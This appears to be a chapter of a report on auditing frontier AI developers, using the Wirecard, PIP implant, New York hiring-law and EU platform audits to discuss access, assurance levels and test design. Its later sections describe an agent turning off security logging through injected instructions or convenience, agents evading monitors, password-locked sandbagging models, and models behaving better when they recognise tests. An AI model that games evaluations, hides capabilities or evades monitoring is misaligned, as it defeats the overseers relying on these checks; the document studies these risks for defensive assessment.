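EY had come close to the truth in 2016, when it asked the trustee, Citadelle, about €150 million, The Irish Times (2023) reported from court testimony in Munich. The answer evidently did not match Wirecard's figures, because Wirecard's head of accounting wrote to EY that Citadelle had counted only "direct cash" and that a second confirmation would surely follow. Citadelle confirmed the €150 million the same day, but emailed the confirmation to Wirecard. A former Wirecard manager on trial told the judges that he forged bank statements and confirmations in Citadelle's name in later years.

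OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever held an escrow account there, according to Fortune (2020). One letter to the bank could therefore have exposed the problem. By 2020 Wirecard was claiming the money was in the Philippines, and the banks there told EY that the statements it had seen were fake.

EY called the Wirecard affair an elaborate fraud that even the most robust audit might miss. According to The National, an EY partner said the firm had put more staff and hours into the 2018 accounts and had no basis at the time for refusing to clear them. But extra hours help little if auditors spend them on papers that the client could have forged. According to BTW Media, a Munich court has since voided the 2017 and 2018 accounts because they overstated Wirecard's assets, though it did not decide whether the bank confirmations were forged.

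An assessor should therefore support every key claim with at least one piece of evidence that the auditee does not control. It also matters whether the evidence reaches the assessor directly. Citadelle was formally a separate company, but its second confirmation reached EY's client first.

This rule is harder to follow in AI because there is usually no independent source, like Wirecard's bank, to ask. The model, the logs and the company's records all sit on computers that the developer owns or rents. An assessor can still produce its own evidence by testing the model, and it can choose records at random instead of accepting a prepared selection. It can also compare the version it tested with the one the public uses. The nearest equivalent to Wirecard's bank is a cloud company that rents chips to the developer, since it knows how much computing it sold. Developers that run their own data centres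 have no such outsider, so the assessor would need to inspect their records more closely.

### What each kind of access can answer

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three kinds. With black-box access, the assessor sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access is complete, and lets the assessor train the model further. An assessor may also need special versions of the model and information about the company. Each row of the table gives a kind of access and a question the assessor can't properly answer without it.

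| Access | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Can an ordinary user get dangerous help from the system? |
| Grey-box | How close did the model come to a dangerous answer that it happened not to give? |
| White-box | How much further training would a thief need to remove the model's refusals? |
| Version without safeguards | What could the model do if its filters failed? |
| Reasoning traces (the working a model writes before it answers) | Did the model try and fail, or did its working show it holding back? |
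| Training and compute records | Has the developer trained a more capable model that it has not mentioned? |
| Incident logs | How often have the safeguards failed in real use? |
| Decision records | Did the safety tests finish before managers approved the release? |
| Staff interviews | Do people follow the written procedure when a deadline is close? |

Most evaluators get only the access that ordinary users have, according to Brundage and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues point out that the public product's filters can hide what the model is able to do, and that query limits may leave the assessor with too few results for reliable statistics. Deeper access probably helped in the 2025 auditing game, where the only team to miss the planted objective was the one with black-box access. But an assessor also needs the product as customers receive it, because a version without safeguards, though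 right for measuring ability, can't show whether the safeguards work.

Sometimes the risk lies outside the product. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback, which about 50,000 people had access to. An assessor could have tested the public model every day during that period without finding the gap. To find it, the assessor would have needed a list of every route by which people reach the models, with records of which filters ran on each.

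A request for records can also lead a developer to find problems it has missed. Anthropic discovered the fourth case of its models breaking into outside systems while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

For an early review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. The documents included a draft critique of the report by one of Anthropic's teams. Drafts like this are worth asking for, because a finished report may leave out objections that staff raised while it was being written. All three kinds of evidence came from the auditee, so an assessor should use them mainly to decide where to look. It should choose the interviewees itself, speak to them without their managers, and compare what they say with records made at the time.

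### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) combine access with the length and methods of an audit. Charnock and colleagues' separate scale, AL1 to AL3, covers only the access and information an assessor gets. A contract that specifies "level 2" should also name the scale.

| Level and duration | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
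|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; reasoning traces; some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
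| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Adds grey-box access, samples of training logs, compute and decision records, past incidents, wider interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; broken procedures in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high: several years | Adds white-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
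| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Adds tamper-evident logs, several independent audit teams, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

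At both recommended levels, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it, so a fraud like Wirecard's could go undetected at either level. An appointing body that can't afford AAL-3 can still pay for a direct check on the one or two claims that matter most. For example, it could ask a cloud provider to confirm how much computing power the company used in a given quarter.

The first estimate was safe, since METR had already carried out what Brundage and colleagues count as an AAL-1 audit. Progress towards AAL-2 has been slower than they expected. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with unedited reasoning traces and a wide range of private information. But the pilot covered only a single month, and METR says it was not designed to provide robust accountability.

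METR gained fuller access in October, when some of its staff moved into Anthropic's offices. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and drew on a private version of the company's report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This review is probably the closest anyone has come to AAL-2, though it covered only one subject at one developer. Weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had relied only on the company's internal report.

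AAL-3 now looks unlikely in early 2027. It requires several accredited auditors, engagements lasting years, and payment by someone other than the organization being audited. Some of the technology is also immature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried running evaluations inside secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip that hide each side's data from the other. As of January, they had done this only with small systems not in commercial use.

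### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. The assessor first has to define "novice", "serious cyberattack" and "help". A novice might be someone who has never worked in computer security, and a serious cyberattack might be one that takes over a defended company network. The model might count as helping if novices succeed more often with it than with a search engine and older AI tools.

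At AAL-1, the assessor has a few weeks and a version of the model with the filters off. If 40 novices use the model to attack a simulated network and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 7% at the 95% confidence level, because a rate of 7.2% would produce 40 failures in a row about one time in twenty (0.928⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a 7% success rate, 100,000 novices would carry out 7,000 successful attacks. The assessor can therefore report only that no novice succeeded with the model's help in its own tests.

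An assessor at AAL-2 can repeat some of the developer's cyber tests to see whether the published results were typical, look for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, and read the records of real misuse. It should also check which versions the developer offers, which alone may overturn the claim. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that OpenAI gives vetted security researchers more permissive models. A novice who stole one of those researchers' passwords would meet fewer refusals than a member of the public. The assessor's conclusion therefore has to name the version and safeguards it covers.

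At AAL-3, the assessor can follow the model through updates and new tools, which may give the model new abilities after release. It can learn what a thief could do with the model by training a copy to stop refusing requests, and it can examine how well the company protects the model from theft. It could then say how much any version in use over the period helped novices. But it would still rely on the monitoring system's records of which models the company was running being accurate. AAL-4 aims to remove that reliance with hardware that proves which model ran, so that a developer could not submit a weak model for testing and sell a stronger one.

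None of the four levels would justify the word "cannot". A developer that wants an assessor to sign off on its claim should replace "cannot" with a testable limit.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about giving access. Anthropic says that some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of training and computing, is commercially sensitive. An assessor who knows exactly how a filter works also knows how to get round it. Charnock and colleagues add that people who assess several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them, and that supervising outsiders takes time from staff who may already be overstretched.

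Hurel and colleagues, who ran a taskforce at the British defence institute RUSI with support from Google, cite a leak that followed Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The complete model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Attackers also target assessors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and ran up a large bill on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and now spends more on security.

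The taskforce rated the ability to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, because someone could plant a hidden fault or remove the safeguards. It rated ordinary queries among the least dangerous, though a competitor could use many thousands of them to train an imitation of the model. These ratings are the judgement of experts, including some from AI companies, and many of the taskforce's examples did not involve assessors. The ratings are a reasonable guide to which protections to put in place first, but they are not evidence that outside assessment often causes leaks.

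The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to prove they can protect sensitive information before they receive it. It also says developers should provide "only the minimum information necessary". That limit works well for a fixed test, where both sides know in advance what the assessor needs, but badly for an investigation, because nobody can tell whether a document is necessary until someone has read it. It would be better for the assessor to state the question and the developer to propose the least revealing way to answer it. If they disagree, an independent mediator should decide within days.

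Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers keep weights in secure enclaves or in systems that prevent copying, and issue passwords that expire automatically. Both sides would screen staff, log each session and report breaches, and the assessor would have to destroy its data afterwards. Most of these measures would barely limit the assessment. An assessor rarely needs its own copy of a model, and if Meta had let researchers run experiments on its computers, there would have been no copies to leak.

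Two of these safeguards can damage the assessment if the contract is poorly written. If the developer can read the session logs, it can learn the assessor's private tests and train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues say that a secure environment should also prevent the developer from watching or influencing the tests. An outside custodian could hold the logs in encrypted form and open them only if someone suspects a breach. Destroying the data, as the contract requires, would prevent anyone from later checking whether the assessor's conclusion followed from its evidence. The custodian could keep a sealed copy for a few years.

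A small non-profit assessor may struggle to afford security as strong as a developer's. Whoever pays for the assessment should pay for the assessor's security too. Otherwise, developers will have a good reason to work only with the largest firms.

### Reading rooms and bans on notes

Some material is too sensitive to send outside the company. In other industries, auditors can read such documents on the company's premises, in a supervised room or on a company computer. An assessor on site can see more and can question the people who wrote the documents. But the assessor has to work during the company's hours, often without its own software, and the company may be able to see which files the assessor opens.

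A ban on taking notes does more harm, although nobody seems to have measured its effect on audit quality. Suppose an assessor spends a day with a 200-page risk assessment that contains 60 test results. Without notes, the assessor may remember the overall argument and a handful of figures, which will tend to be the ones the document's writers emphasised. The assessor will probably miss a mismatch between a number on page 30 and another on page 170. Nobody else can check what the assessor remembers, and if the developer later disputes a finding, the assessor has no notes to support it.

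The assessor should instead be able to take notes that stay in the room. If the assessor wants to take any notes out, the developer can review them, but only for the kinds of secret listed in the contract. The assessor should record what it had to leave behind. Two people should read each important document. If the assessor's colleagues outside the company write the conclusions, at least one of them should visit and read the evidence for the main findings. Otherwise they rely on a summary, much as EY relied on the trustee.

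If a ban on notes is unavoidable, the assessor can still report an impression of the document, but it should not claim to have verified the figures.

### When the developer refuses

Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite two accounting standards, the international ISA 705 and the American AS 3105, but "adverse inference" suggests a harsher response than these standards prescribe. An auditor who can't get enough evidence about one part of the accounts gives a qualified opinion, which excludes that part. If the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor declines to give any opinion. An adverse opinion, which states that the accounts are wrong, requires evidence that they are.

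AI assessors should make the same distinction. If a developer refuses to show its incident logs, the assessor should say that it reached no conclusion about incidents. The refusal does not prove that incidents occurred, but the assessor should not call the system safe based on the other evidence.

A refusal is more suspicious when developers without a serious problem would rarely refuse the same request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer in five has a serious problem, and that half of those refuse a certain request. If only 10% of the others refuse, the chance that a developer who refuses has a problem is (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 56%. If 40% of the others refuse, the chance is about 24%, close to the original 20%. Refusing to hand over copies of the weights is therefore weak evidence of a problem, because almost any careful developer would refuse. Refusing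 to let the assessor run tests on the developer's own secure computers is more suspicious.

If a developer refuses access, the assessor should first ask for the reason and for another way to answer the question. For example, if the law prevents foreign nationals from seeing certain weapons data, a government tester with the right clearance could run the tests that use it. If the developer offers neither a good reason nor an alternative, anyone deciding whether to release or buy the model should assume the worst plausible answer. A developer that won't provide a version without safeguards, for instance, should get no credit for low scores on tests of dangerous capability, since the safeguards may have caused them.

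Delay can have the same effect as refusal. The contract should set a deadline for each request, perhaps ten working days, after which silence counts as a refusal.

None of this helps outsiders who never learn that the developer refused a request. When EY finally declined to sign Wirecard's 2019 accounts, the shares fell 60% in a day, according to the South China Morning Post's *German payments firm Wirecard shares plunge as auditor finds US$2.1 billion missing*. Investors notice a missing audit because listed companies must have one, but few people would notice if an AI developer quietly left a voluntary assessment, as METR's pilot allowed developers to do. Until the law gives assessors a right of access, the contract should let them publish what they asked for, what they received and what the developer refused.

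## Designing tests that go beyond a checklist

Auditors can miss decisive evidence in front of them because their checklist doesn't require a closer look. This seems to have happened at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that secretly filled breast implants with unapproved silicone gel from 2002 to 2010. Its auditors checked the purchasing department, where the records showed that PIP was not buying enough of the approved gel.

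### Thirteen inspections of an implant maker

To sell its implants in the European Union, PIP needed a certificate from a notified body. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a German company separate from the TÜV SÜD of the Brumadinho case. TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP : la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès*. The scandal affected about 30,000 women in France and tens of thousands abroad. More than 18,000 of the women in France had their implants removed.

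The audits covered PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking implants. From 2004 they also covered the implants' design file. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes the auditor's role as verifying the manufacturer's procedures, not testing finished products. PIP gave the auditors batch files and manufacturing instructions to show that it used only the approved gel, from the supplier NuSil.

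*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, gives the fullest account of the concealment. PIP deleted its purchases of the other gel from its computer records, and staff hid the gel when they learned an audit was coming. But they did not alter the entries for NuSil gel. Purchases of it had dropped abruptly from 2002, and PIP bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants. French health inspectors found the wrong gel during a two-day inspection in March 2010.

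An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence had called this mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit, and the Cour de cassation accepted its reasoning. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP hid the gel only when it expected auditors. Asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered would also have exposed it, much as a letter to Wirecard's supposed bank would have exposed the missing cash.

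TÜV Rheinland argued that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel among many raw materials, then allow for old stock and cancelled orders. The company also said that PIP's implants ruptured no more often than other makers' until late 2009, so nothing prompted a deeper check. This defence would be reasonable if purchases had been 10% too low, but it is much weaker for a year with no purchases, especially as the auditors told criminal investigators that checking raw material supplies was one of the first steps in such an audit.

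### What the certifier owed and what patients assumed

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. German judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a notified body. The court ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to inspect without notice, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. However, if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

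The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect the people who use the devices. But the certifier only had to check that PIP had a system for using the right gel, and to look further if something seemed wrong. It could have met the routine legal requirements without ever seeing the gel. Patients probably assumed from the certificate that somebody outside PIP had checked what was in the implants. The French judges found that TÜV Rheinland had failed even in its narrower duty, because the purchasing records were a warning sign.

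The Court of Justice left liability to national law, and the French cases are unfinished. In 2021 the Aix court admitted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 whose documents did not show they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duties, but overturned other parts of the judgment. The Aix court had held the company responsible for implants certified from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004.

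What remained of this and several related cases went to the Lyon Court of Appeal, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses : la responsabilité du certificateur allemand confirmée*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet, and TÜV Rheinland points out that its rulings will be open to appeal. The company also stresses that the criminal courts treated it as a victim of PIP's fraud, though a victim of fraud can also have been careless.

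The EU's 2017 medical device regulation required surprise audits at least once every five years. A reform now before the European Parliament would largely abolish them, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. TÜV-Verband represents inspection companies, including TÜV Rheinland, that earn money from these audits. Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, and TÜV-Verband complained that it had missed a chance to make patients safer.

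### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly independent audits of some AI systems that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. The auditor must test the system for differences by sex and race, and the employer must publish a summary.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes one far below 0.8 can still comply.

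For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to job applicants. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it applies only if the tool replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Two companies can therefore use the same software when only one may need an audit. Each employer decides whether its tool meets the legal condition.

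For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for well over a year and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Over 98% of those companies use software to track job applications, according to an industry report, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

The published figures can also be misleading even when the arithmetic is right, because many applicants do not state their sex or race. Suppose 20 more women applied in the example above without giving their sex, and the tool rejected them all. The true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, or 33%, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that many tools could be below the 0.8 line. Auditors have to complete the required table, but they have no duty to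 ask about the people missing from it.

The city did little to catch bad audits. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's public auditor, called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department responsible for enforcement reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Complaints weren't a reliable safeguard either, because 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about these tools never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

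### Europe's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to judge whether they meet their obligations under the Act, as DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains. Those obligations include assessing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content. The first audits, published in late 2024, covered 19 services and 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*.

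In the first round of audits under the Digital Services Act, every service except Wikipedia got a negative verdict, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the second round, 19 of the 21 services that had published their audits got negative verdicts. Snapchat's verdict was positive with comments, and only Stripchat, a pornography site, got a fully positive one.

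A count of individual findings looks very different. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) found that 79% of findings were positive in the second round, up from 72% in the first, while the negative share fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG carries out these audits, including TikTok's, so it has an interest in the subject. But both sets of figures can be right, because one failed obligation is enough to make the overall verdict negative.

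Neither number helps a parent much in judging whether a platform is safe for a child. The overall verdict barely distinguishes between platforms, and the percentage gives a duty to publish contact details the same weight as a duty to protect children. The rise to 79% could mean that platforms improved, that auditors became more lenient, or that the mix of platforms changed.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (DSA Observatory, 2025) notes that platforms had defined some of the compliance benchmarks disclosed in their audit reports. It also notes that X, formerly Twitter, replaced its auditor, FTI Consulting, with BDO after FTI had criticised X over obligations that the European Commission was already investigating. This does not show that BDO was more lenient.

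Europe did better than New York at making audits easy to compare. In Europe, the platforms that must publish are publicly known, so a missing report is easy to notice. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the documents legalistic and hard to understand, but they could collect several years of them in one searchable library. In New York, some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the previous one, so the older audits disappeared.

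### What checklists do well

New York's inspectors might have found more problems if they had used a checklist. Their department had a formal workbook for reviewing audits, and the comptroller found that staff hadn't used it.

A fixed list ensures that every assessor covers the same minimum and lets readers compare one developer with another. It also leaves less room for favouritism. An assessor who wants to please a developer can easily spend less time on a difficult question, but would have to lie to tick a box for a document that doesn't exist.

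Studies of surgery give mixed evidence on whether checklists reduce harm. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced a 19-item safety checklist, but the study had no control group. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, which had to report publicly whether they used such a checklist. Nearly all reported using one, but deaths did not fall significantly. Staff may have ticked boxes without making the checks, though the study could not establish this.

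In an AI assessment, a checklist suits facts that a competent person can confirm the same way every time, but each of these facts leaves a harder question unanswered.

| Checklist item | Question for an open investigation |
|---|---|
| Did the safety tests finish before managers approved the release? | Did those tests measure the danger? |
| Are the filters running on every route to the model? | Can a determined attacker get past them? |
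| Does the model resist all attacks on a published list? | Does it resist attacks that nobody has listed? |
| Did incident reports go out by the deadline? | Did staff recognise every incident? |

The items on the left are cheap, and an assessor should finish them first because a failure there may change the rest of the plan. They shouldn't take up most of the budget.

### From a threat model to a claim that can fail

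A test plan should start with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm, how, and which safeguards are meant to prevent it. Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that manages companies' servers. The agent could turn off security logging, the record of who did what on each server, which would leave no trace of a later break-in. It might do this because an attacker has hidden instructions in a document it reads, or because the logging slows down its task.

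The developer says the agent is "safe for enterprise use". No test could refute that, so the assessor needs narrower claims, such as these:

- **Claim A:** In ordinary use, the agent weakens logging without permission in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks.
- **Claim B:** If the agent did try to weaken logging, it would get past the developer's monitoring system in fewer than 1 in 20 attempts.

Claim A is about what the agent tends to do and claim B is about what it can do, so they need different tests. The assessor should write down both claims, and the results that would refute them, before seeing any data. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the ones a company has chosen. If the developer chose the limits in claims A and B, the assessor should at least say whether those limits are strict enough for the customers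 who rely on them.

The assessor then checks that each test measures what the claim is about. An exam on the company's logging policy would show only that the agent knows the rules. Difficulty also matters. The Frontier Model Forum warns that tests can be too easy to signal danger before a model becomes dangerous, or too hard to reveal risks the model already poses.

### How hard to try

A failed attempt to bring out an ability is informative only if the assessor tried hard. For claim B, the plan should therefore include an elicitation budget that states the working days, computing power, tools and number of attempts the assessor will use, and whether the assessor may train the model further.

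The number of attempts alone can change the result. An agent that gets past the monitor in 2% of attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Bradley Brown and colleagues showed a similar effect in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), where a model that fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each fixed 56% with 250. Repeated attempts help if someone can tell which one succeeded and failures have no consequences. An agent trying to evade a monitor may not get a second attempt, so the assessor should report the success rate for a single attempt as well as for many.

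Further training helps assessors when a model may have abilities that its test results don't show. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples was often enough to restore the full ability without the password. The researchers had planted this weakness themselves and knew what to look for, so the method may work less well on one that nobody planted.

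The budget for a test should reflect how much effort a real attacker could make. A thief with a stolen copy of the model could work on it for months, while a customer who misuses the product has less time and fewer tools. An assessor usually can't match the thief's effort, but it can record how the result changes with effort. Suppose the agent gets past the monitor in 1 of 100 attempts after a day's work on the prompts, and in 12 of 100 after two weeks. The second result refutes claim B, which an assessor with only a day would have supported. If the rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the assessor should report that the test did not reach the limit of the agent's ability.

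### Tests the developer has not seen

PIP's staff could hide the gel because they knew when the auditors were coming. An AI developer can also prepare its model for a test, even by accident, if the test questions end up in its training data.

The assessor should write new tests and keep them private. But a developer can't fix a fault or dispute a finding without seeing the test behind it. One solution is for the assessor to write 100 scenarios, share 50 chosen at random with the developer after the first assessment, and run all 100 on the next version.

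Suppose the new version fails six scenarios, all among the 50 that the developer has never seen. If sharing the other 50 had made no difference, the chance of all six failures falling in the unseen half would be about 1.3%. The developer has probably fixed the examples it saw but not the underlying problem. The assessor should then replace the shared scenarios with new ones, which makes this method expensive to maintain.

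Unannounced checks also help with the organisational part of an assessment. If the contract allows it, an assessor could ask on a random day to see which filters are running.

### Searching for failures

A fixed set of scenarios, even a secret one, covers only what its writers thought of. The assessor also needs people and programs that look for failures and follow up on promising leads. If the agent hesitates over an instruction hidden in an invoice, a tester might try the same instruction in an email from the customer's chief executive, then in an error message. Another AI model can generate thousands of these variations, and this was one of the more effective approaches in AuditBench.

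To estimate how often an agent would turn off logging in ordinary use, the assessor needs a random sample of ordinary tasks, separate from any deliberate search for failures. If testers search for ways to make the agent turn off logging and find 15, that number depends mostly on how long they looked, so it isn't a failure rate. Combining the search results with the random sample would make the agent look far worse than it is in normal use, or far better than it is under attack.

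PIP's auditors could have found the fraud by comparing two numbers that should have matched, and AI assessors can do the same. In the example, the agent logs the commands it gives, and the servers separately record the commands they receive. If the agent's log contains 10,000 commands and the servers received 10,400, somebody has to account for the other 400. The cause may be innocent, such as automatic retries. The comparison takes an afternoon, and nobody has to guess in advance what the agent might do.

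### Checking that the tested model is the deployed one

None of these results apply to customers who get a different system from the one tested. LMArena is a public ranking of AI models based on users' votes. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation, and it came second. The publicly released version came 32nd when it was ranked later.

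Differences can also arise without the developer's involvement. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's openly available Llama models, and found that 11 gave answers with a different statistical pattern from the original models. Companies that run models sometimes compress them to save money, which can change how the models behave.

An assessor with enough access can check that the tested model is the one serving customers by comparing cryptographic fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a model's files that change if any part of the files changes. The check should also cover the standing instructions, filters and tools, because an otherwise harmless model may be dangerous if it can change server settings. An assessor without this access can send the same few hundred questions to both systems and compare the answers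 statistically. It should use an ordinary customer account so that the developer can't tell which requests come from the assessor.

### When to test again

Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit's findings lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold, and that major changes trigger a new review. For the server agent, the contract could name these triggers:

- The developer retrains the model or replaces it.
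- The agent gets a new tool or wider permissions.
- The developer changes the filters, the monitoring system or the standing instructions.
- Someone reports that the agent weakened logging in real use.
- Researchers publish a method that makes similar models much more capable or breaks similar safeguards.
- Six months pass without any of these.

Not every trigger needs a full assessment. After a change to the standing instructions, the assessor might spend a day repeating the secret scenarios, while a new model would need the whole plan. If every small update required weeks of testing, developers would delay security fixes or stop reporting changes. The assessor, not the developer, should decide which changes are small.

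### When the model recognises a test

A test of claim A assumes that the agent behaves as it would with a real customer. That assumption is doubtful if the agent can tell that it is being tested.

By 2025, models could often tell tests from real use. Joe Needham and colleagues gave them 1,000 prompts and records from 61 sources and asked which came from tests and which from real use. For a random pair of one test and one real case, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. The human comparison group reached 92%, and guessing would give 50%.

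Models also behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. In their tests it reduced the rate of such behaviour in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models also often wrote in their reasoning that someone was probably testing them. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert rule-breaking became less common if the model believed it was in a test and more common if it did not, so part of the improvement may disappear in real use. That month Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more in some tests when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. In the 2026 simulations of the Mythos 5 attack, Anthropic's newer models behaved much better but suspected a test far more often, so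 part of their improvement may likewise disappear in real use.

Bad behaviour in a test remains strong evidence, since a model that misbehaves when it may be under observation could well do so elsewhere. Good behaviour needs more support, because the model may have recognised the test. The assessor can count how often the model mentions being tested, but this misses cases where it suspects a test without writing that down. The assessor can make tests more realistic by building them from records of real tasks, with customers' private details removed. With white-box access, it can also repeat Anthropic's experiment and see whether suppressing the model's recognition of tests changes the result. It should also examine a random sample of the agent's work for real customers, where there is no test to recognise.

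### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose that the assessor gives the agent 300 ordinary tasks and it never weakens the logging. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to one in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 runs, the bound is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but these runs can't rule out a rate of nearly 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million similar tasks.

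| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures still possible in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Claim A set a limit of 1 in 1,000, so supporting the claim would take about 3,000 clean runs. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The runs also have to be independent. An assessor that writes 30 scenarios and runs each ten times has 300 runs, but if the scenario largely determines what the agent does, those runs provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones. The bound would then be close to 10%. It is usually better to spend the money on more scenarios than on more repetitions.

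The bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. Suppose a tenth of customers' tasks involve an old type of server that the assessor never included. The 300 runs provide no direct evidence about those tasks, and the agent might fail all of them. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 11% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%) without contradicting the results. An attacker makes this worse by choosing the tasks the agent is most likely to fail.

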